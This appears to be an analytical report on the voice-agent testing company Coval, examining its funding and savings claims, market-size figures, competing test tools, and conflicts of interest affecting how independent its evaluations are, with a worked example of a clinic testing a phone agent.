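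The clinic could copy Waymo's staged approach on a small scale. At first, a receptionist listens to each call and takes over if the agent makes a mistake, like the trained person at the wheel. After each takeover, the clinic can restart the conversation from that point with a simulated patient to see whether the agent would have recovered. If the results are good, the agent can handle simple requests alone for a few hours a day, and then for longer. This takes staff time, and some patients will have a worse call than they would with a receptionist, but it tests the agent with real patients, which simulated calls cannot do.

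The comparison with cars works best for rare, serious failures. If an agent reveals a patient's details in one call out of 10,000, the clinic would need 960,000 calls, or 80 years, to estimate the rate to within 20%. A simulation can create the dangerous situation on purpose, as Waymo does with its simulated emergencies. If one caller in 5,000 is an impostor, the clinic would hear from one about every five months, but it could simulate 300 in an hour. If the agent reveals nothing to any of them, the clinic can rule out a failure rate above 1% per attempt, or about one leak in 500,000 calls overall. That last figure holds only if the simulated impostors are as cunning as real ones and the clinic's estimate of how often impostors call is correct.

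## The company's business claims, its rivals and its independence

A clinic that wants to simulate calls can pay Coval or one of its rivals, or set up a free tool itself. The figures Coval published with its funding round suggest that its product saves a lot of time, but Coval did not publish the information a buyer would need to check them.

### Savings and growth

In its press release, Coval writes that Zoom and more than 60 other companies use its software to "reduce manual QA processes by up to 30x". QA, or quality assurance, here means people checking calls by hand. Coval doesn't say which customer achieved this, how that customer worked before, or whether the 30 refers to hours, calls or money. "Up to" also means that the figure describes only the best result, so other customers may have reduced their manual work by much less.

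Amazon's *Evaluate your Amazon Nova Sonic voice agent at scale, no microphone required* (2026), which introduces a free test tool for its Nova Sonic speech model, gives a rough idea of how long manual testing takes. Testing 50 scenarios with three personas each takes 150 calls, or ten hours at four minutes a call. A thirtyfold cut would leave 20 minutes, enough to listen to five of those calls. If 30 calls failed and someone listened to each, the review alone would take two hours, so the time needed would fall fivefold at most. Staff also have to write the test cases and correct the judge. A clinic that never made 150 calls by hand would not save those ten hours, although it would get a much more thorough test.

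To measure the saving properly, the clinic could test every other release by hand and the rest with Coval, and count all the staff time each method takes. It should also plant the same kinds of faults in both sets of releases, because saving time is no improvement if more faults reach patients. Coval would need results like this from many customers, and the median would be more useful to buyers than the maximum. Coval's *Voice AI 2026* similarly advises buyers of voice agents to look at cost per resolution, staff hours saved and customer satisfaction "versus baseline".

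Coval also writes that its customers "increase voice agent deployment times by up to 10x". Read literally, this means that launches take ten times longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Coval raises $28M series A to address AI voice agent reliability, compliance* repeats the wording, while The Next Web writes that customers deploy up to 10 times faster, which is surely what Coval meant. But testing is only part of the work of launching an agent, and this limits how much faster testing can help:

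overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/r)

Here s is the share of launch time that testing used to take, and r is how many times faster testing has become. If testing took half the time and is now 30 times faster, the whole launch is only 1.9 times faster. To make the launch ten times faster, testing would need to have taken 93% of the time. That could be true of a small change to a prompt, which a developer writes in minutes and colleagues then test for days. It is hard to believe for a new agent that developers first have to connect to a company's records.

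The most detailed customer story is about Krew, which builds voice agents for servicing consumer credit. Coval (2025) writes that Krew started testing within days and cut its "time-to-insight from days to minutes", but doesn't report Krew's hours of manual work or failure rates before or after it adopted Coval. Krew's representative, who used to benchmark speech models at Artificial Analysis, says that Coval's results are more consistent than those of other platforms. His background makes this more credible than an ordinary testimonial, though Coval chose the customer and published the interview.

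Coval says it runs "tens of millions of evaluations" but doesn't give a period or define an evaluation, which could be a whole call or one metric applied to one call. If the clinic scored its 840 calls on ten metrics, that could count as 840 evaluations or 8,400. Krew runs over 10,000 a month, and 60 customers like Krew would take about 17 months to reach ten million. The total is plausible if it covers Coval's whole history or includes some much larger customers. It suggests that customers use the product heavily, but it doesn't measure how many faults the product helps them find.

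Coval's revenue grew tenfold in a year, according to The Next Web, but the company hasn't disclosed the amount. In its job advertisement *Account Executive*, Coval also claims tenfold growth and mentions a staff of nine and "six-figure enterprise deals". At $100,000 a contract, growing from $1 million to $10 million would take 90 new contracts, more than Coval's stated number of customers, while growing from $100,000 to $1 million would take nine. Its starting revenue was therefore probably low, unless some contracts are much larger. To assess the growth, an outsider would need the revenue at two dates and the share of customers that renew. Some companies in the field do publish their revenue. The voice-agent platform Retell had annual recurring revenue of over $40 million in January 2026, according to AssemblyAI, which sells speech models.

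The advertisement also mentions a $6 million seed round, but subtracting the $28 million Series A from the stated total of $31 million leaves only about $3 million. That is much closer to the $3.3 million round Coval announced in January 2025, in a blog post listed by Plushcap. Startup Intros counts two early rounds totaling $3.8 million. Coval may have raised more seed money that it left out of the total, or the advertisement may be wrong. The press release's list of investors is incomplete, since it omits MaC Venture Capital, which led the seed round and still calls Coval "our portfolio company" in *Coval raises $28M to make better voice agents*.

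### Market figures

Coval wrote in its release that the voice recognition market would be worth more than $20 billion by 2031. On the same day, Norwest wrote that the market had already passed $22 billion this year. If both figures describe the same market, it would hardly grow in five years.

Norwest names no source for its $22 billion figure, but Speech Technology Magazine's *Cash Flows in to Speech Company Coffers* attributes the same figure to Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm. Mordor's *Voice Recognition* (2026) forecasts that the market will reach $61.71 billion by 2031, about three times Coval's figure. It attributes the growth to AI chips in devices, new emergency communications networks and systems that identify customers by voice. Much of this market therefore seems to have little to do with agents that answer the phone.

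The origin of Coval's $20 billion figure is less clear. The closest match is MarketsandMarkets' *AI Voice Generator Market*, which forecasts $20.71 billion by 2031. That market covers narration, voiceovers and dubbing, so if this is the source, Coval used a forecast for software that produces speech to describe software that recognises it. The match could also be a coincidence. MarketsandMarkets' *Speech and Voice Recognition Market* forecasts $23.11 billion by 2030, which would also fit "more than $20 billion". 360iResearch's *Voice & Speech Recognition Technology Market* gives much higher figures than Mordor or MarketsandMarkets.

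| Publisher | Market | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 ($bn) | Forecast ($bn) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MarketsandMarkets | Speech and voice recognition | 9.66 | – | 23.11 by 2030 |
| Mordor Intelligence | Voice recognition | 18.39 | 22.49 | 61.71 by 2031 |
| 360iResearch | Voice and speech recognition | 30.47 | 38.09 | 152.41 by 2032 |
| MarketsandMarkets | AI voice generators | 4.16 | – | 20.71 by 2031 |

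The three estimates of the voice recognition market in 2025 differ by a factor of three, even though the year was over when Mordor published its report. The firms probably differ this much because they count different things as voice recognition. None of the figures measures what businesses spend on testing voice agents.

Coval also cites more than $7 billion of investment in voice AI in the first quarter of 2026. The same figure appeared eight weeks earlier in *Voice AI Investment Surges as Enterprise Applications Gain Traction* (Renbarger, 2026), an article in the newsletter Newcomer that names ElevenLabs, Synthesia and Runway among the companies that raised money. Runway is known mainly for video. Those three rounds and a $250 million round for Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, add up to under $1.3 billion, less than a fifth of the total. Without a list of the companies that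 raised the rest, nobody can tell how many of them build phone agents.

Norwest's claim that contact centres "will save $80 billion in 2026" comes from a forecast that Gartner (2022), a research and advisory firm, made in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gartner assumed that there were about 17 million contact-centre workers worldwide and that AI would automate one in ten of their interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%. That saving is about $4,700 per worker. If automating a tenth of interactions saves a tenth of labour costs, the average worker would have to cost $47,000 a year, which seems high for a worldwide workforce. Gartner also expected savings from calls that AI handles only in part, which could account for some of the difference.

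Gartner's recent work is more cautious. Its April survey (Gartner, 2026) found that 31% of customer-service leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 63% were reducing staff gradually by not replacing people who left. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolved, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects AI suppliers to stop subsidising their prices and harder tasks to use more computing. Present costs can be far lower. Grok Voice cost about 47 cents per completed call on Veris AI's electricity billing line, though this excludes the cost of the staff who build and maintain an agent.

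Norwest also writes that enterprise adoption "has tripled", but gives no time period or source. Funding for companies that evaluate AI agents is more relevant to Coval's own business. It reached $272 million in the first nine months of 2026, up from $166 million a year earlier, according to Dealroom figures in Nexithon Technologies' *Plurai's $13M Bet* (2026). Coval's round would be about a tenth of the $272 million.

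### Rivals

Hamming is probably Coval's closest rival. Axios reported its $3.8 million seed round for testing voice agents, and The Next Web says it concentrates on regulatory edge cases in healthcare and finance. Hamming says its tests include attempts to trick an agent into breaking its rules or leaking personal data, and it turns failed live calls into regression tests, as Coval does. In a comparison of the two products, Hamming argues that Coval's wide range of developer tools doesn't prove that its tests go deeper. Coval publishes comparisons too, including some between two of its rivals. The clinic should treat all these comparisons as advertising. It could compare the products better by planting ten faults in its own agent and counting how many each product finds in a trial.

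Roark, another Y Combinator company, tests updated agents by replaying real calls, and has replayed more than 10 million minutes of them. The clinic could test with its own patients' accents and hesitations without having to imitate them. But if the updated agent asks a question that wasn't in the original call, the recording has no reply to it.

Raindrop has raised $50 million in total, more than Coval, and isn't limited to voice. *Raindrop hits $50m in funding to catch AI agents failing in production* (Dina, 2026) describes how the company reads the traces of live agents and flags invented answers, misused tools and changes in behaviour after a model upgrade. In September Raindrop launched Simulations, which replays real traffic against each proposed change to an agent. Raindrop argues that tests written in advance mostly catch failures the team has already thought of, which is a fair objection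 to the clinic's 40 test cases. However, real traffic contains only what earlier customers asked for, and a clinic that hasn't launched its agent has no traffic to replay.

Plurai raised a $13 million seed round in November. Its founders worked on simulation for autonomous driving, as Hopkins did. Plurai builds a copy of a business's tools and policies and runs thousands of simulated users against it, some of them hostile. It then uses the results to train small models that check every action of the live agent. Nexithon Technologies points out that the copy will have any gaps that are in the business's documents. If the clinic's written policy doesn't mention that receptionists always ask for a date of birth, the simulation won't test whether the agent asks for one.

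Plurai's marketing compares a customer's new model for routing support-portal requests with the customer's existing one, Claude Haiku without reasoning. The new model resolved 89% of requests, compared with 69% for the old one, and the cost per 1,000 calls fell from $2.87 to $0.076. Plurai reported these numbers itself, and they concern a model it sells rather than its tests, but a buyer can see the task, the alternative and the units, which are missing from Coval's "30x" claim.

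Veris AI's two benchmarks give each call its own copy of the business's records, and the company puts the most emphasis on whether the agent changed them correctly. This check matters more to the clinic than how much each company has raised, because a false confirmation is easy to miss without a test diary. A business with a year of recorded calls could gain more from replaying them than the clinic could.

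### Tools from model and platform makers

The clinic may not need to buy anything, because OpenAI publishes a free test program for GPT-Live. The program has three modes. "Crawl" converts a written request into speech and plays it to the agent. "Walk" plays a recording and can add telephone sound, echo, lost audio or background voices. In "Run", a simulated caller with a private goal holds a whole conversation with the agent. All three modes check the booking records as well as the conversation. OpenAI advises developers to start with single requests because a failure in a long conversation has many possible causes.

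In "Run", however, GPT-Live also plays the caller. If the model tends to pronounce a name in a particular way, the agent may understand the name from this caller but not from a patient. The clinic would need to change the program to test an agent from another company.

Google's tool for building agents also has test personas. Google Cloud's *EvaluationPersona* lets a developer set the caller's personality, voice and speaking rate, and choose a call centre, traffic, children or a café as the background. Coval's settings are nearly the same, so personas alone are unlikely to protect it from competition. Amazon's free program for Nova Sonic runs complete conversations and scores them with an LLM judge. Retell sells a service that monitors all the calls its own platform handles.

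Coval's main argument against do-it-yourself testing is that it is harder than it looks. Krew's representative agrees, and says that measuring the delay a caller hears takes a lot of work. In the freight tests, the agents' own timings differed from what listeners heard, which supports his point. For a clinic with one agent on GPT-Live, OpenAI's program may still be enough. A business that wants to compare GPT-Live with Gemini needs a test that treats both the same way, and neither OpenAI nor Google has much reason to build one.

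### How independent is Coval?

The Next Web argues for an independent tester: "A referee that works for one team is not much of a referee." A company that sells an agent can test it under the conditions that suit it best. Gradium (2026), which sells text-to-speech models, says in a post about Coval's benchmark of such models that vendors often test with simple sentences and controlled traffic. Coval doesn't sell the models it compares, so it gains nothing directly when one of them wins.

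Twilio, which sells phone infrastructure, owns part of Coval. The Next Web interprets the investment as a sign that Twilio wants testing to stay separate, since it could have built its own tool. But the stake could create a conflict of interest. If Coval found that the clinic's calls had a shorter delay on another company's phone lines, telling the clinic would help a client but take business from a shareholder. There is no evidence that Coval has softened such a result, and the press release doesn't say how large Twilio's stake is or whether it brings any control.

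Deepgram is a Coval customer, and Coval's *Best Speech-to-Text Providers in 2026* compares Deepgram's speech-to-text with that of its competitors. Tech Defused reported that Deepgram's Aura-2 voice has also come first in Coval's public text-to-speech benchmark. Jilani's post for Deepgram, *Aura-2 Leads Coval's Real-Time TTS Benchmarks*, promotes the result as an independent evaluation, but Coval does not have the distance from its customer that "independent" implies.

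The later rankings are some evidence of Coval's independence, because any advantage Deepgram may have gained by being a customer didn't last. Gradium led on 13 May. In July, Palabra (2026) announced that it was first, with a delay of 104 milliseconds, about half that of its nearest competitor. By 8 September, according to a later page by Gradium (2026), Fluxions had a model at 51 milliseconds and Inworld had one at 75, while Gradium's own delay was 214. Coval also publishes the code and the test sentences, so a vendor that thinks its result is unfair can run the benchmark itself.

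Even an open benchmark depends on choices about what to measure. In May, Gradium described the delay as the time until the first piece of audio arrives. In its July announcement, Palabra said the delay also includes any silence before the first audible sound. A voice that begins with 100 milliseconds of silence would look 100 milliseconds faster by Gradium's definition than by Palabra's. If Coval changed the definition between May and July, the two months' results aren't comparable.

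The benchmark is also good publicity for both Coval and the companies that do well on it. Palabra's announcement quotes Hopkins explaining why its result is "significant", and Baseten advertises that it leads Coval's speech-to-text benchmark. Hopkins may be right about Palabra, but appearing in its publicity will make it harder to convince lower-ranked companies that the benchmark is fair.

In most of Coval's paid work, unlike in these benchmarks, the client chooses the test cases, the metrics and the pass mark. This is sensible when the clinic tests an agent for its own use, because the clinic will have to deal with any patient who arrives on the wrong day and so has good reason to look for faults.

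A company that sells agents can also use the test results to win customers. Krew's representative says he can print a report for customers that shows a "trusted third party" giving "a check mark of approval", and Coval advertises such reports as a way to speed up sales. Krew has good reason to find faults, since a bank could drop it after a serious one. But once a report helps to win a contract, Krew gains from a high score even if the test was easy.

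A seller can improve its score by running a test several times and showing the customer only the best report, even if Coval's measurements are honest and correct. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of calls and the seller tests it with 30 independent calls. The chance of at least 29 successes is about 18%. If the seller runs the test five times, the chance that at least one report shows 29 or more successes is about 64%.

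Krew's representative expects outside audits of AI to become as normal as audits of financial statements. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but other bodies set the accounting rules, and auditors aren't supposed to check work they designed themselves. Coval's website offers help with designing simulations and choosing the right metrics. Its slogan there is "Evaluation isn't a gate. It's an engine." That describes a good tool for improving an agent, but a bank deciding whether to let an agent speak to its customers needs a check that can stop the agent from being used.

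Testers can also have an incentive to produce too many failures. Nexithon Technologies warns that a team rewarded for the number of simulated failures it catches will write scenarios that fail. A testing company could impress the clinic with 200 failures, most of them from requests that no patient would make. The clinic can guard against this by checking which failures also occur in real calls.

Coval may find it harder to stay neutral between vendors. Norwest writes that the company's long-term plan is a "Voice OS", one system for monitoring, compliance, fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular use) and inference (running the model). If Coval sold fine-tuning and inference, it would be testing agents that ran on its own models or servers, the conflict of interest that The Next Web thought an outside company would avoid.

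A buyer can solve many of these problems by commissioning its own test. A clinic offered an agent can write its own test cases, keep them secret from the vendor and pay Coval to run them. It should fix the number of calls and the pass mark beforehand, ask for the results of every run, and have a receptionist check some of the calls marked as passes against the diary. If it has only the vendor's report, it should at least ask who wrote the test cases, how many runs the vendor made and which version of the agent took the calls.
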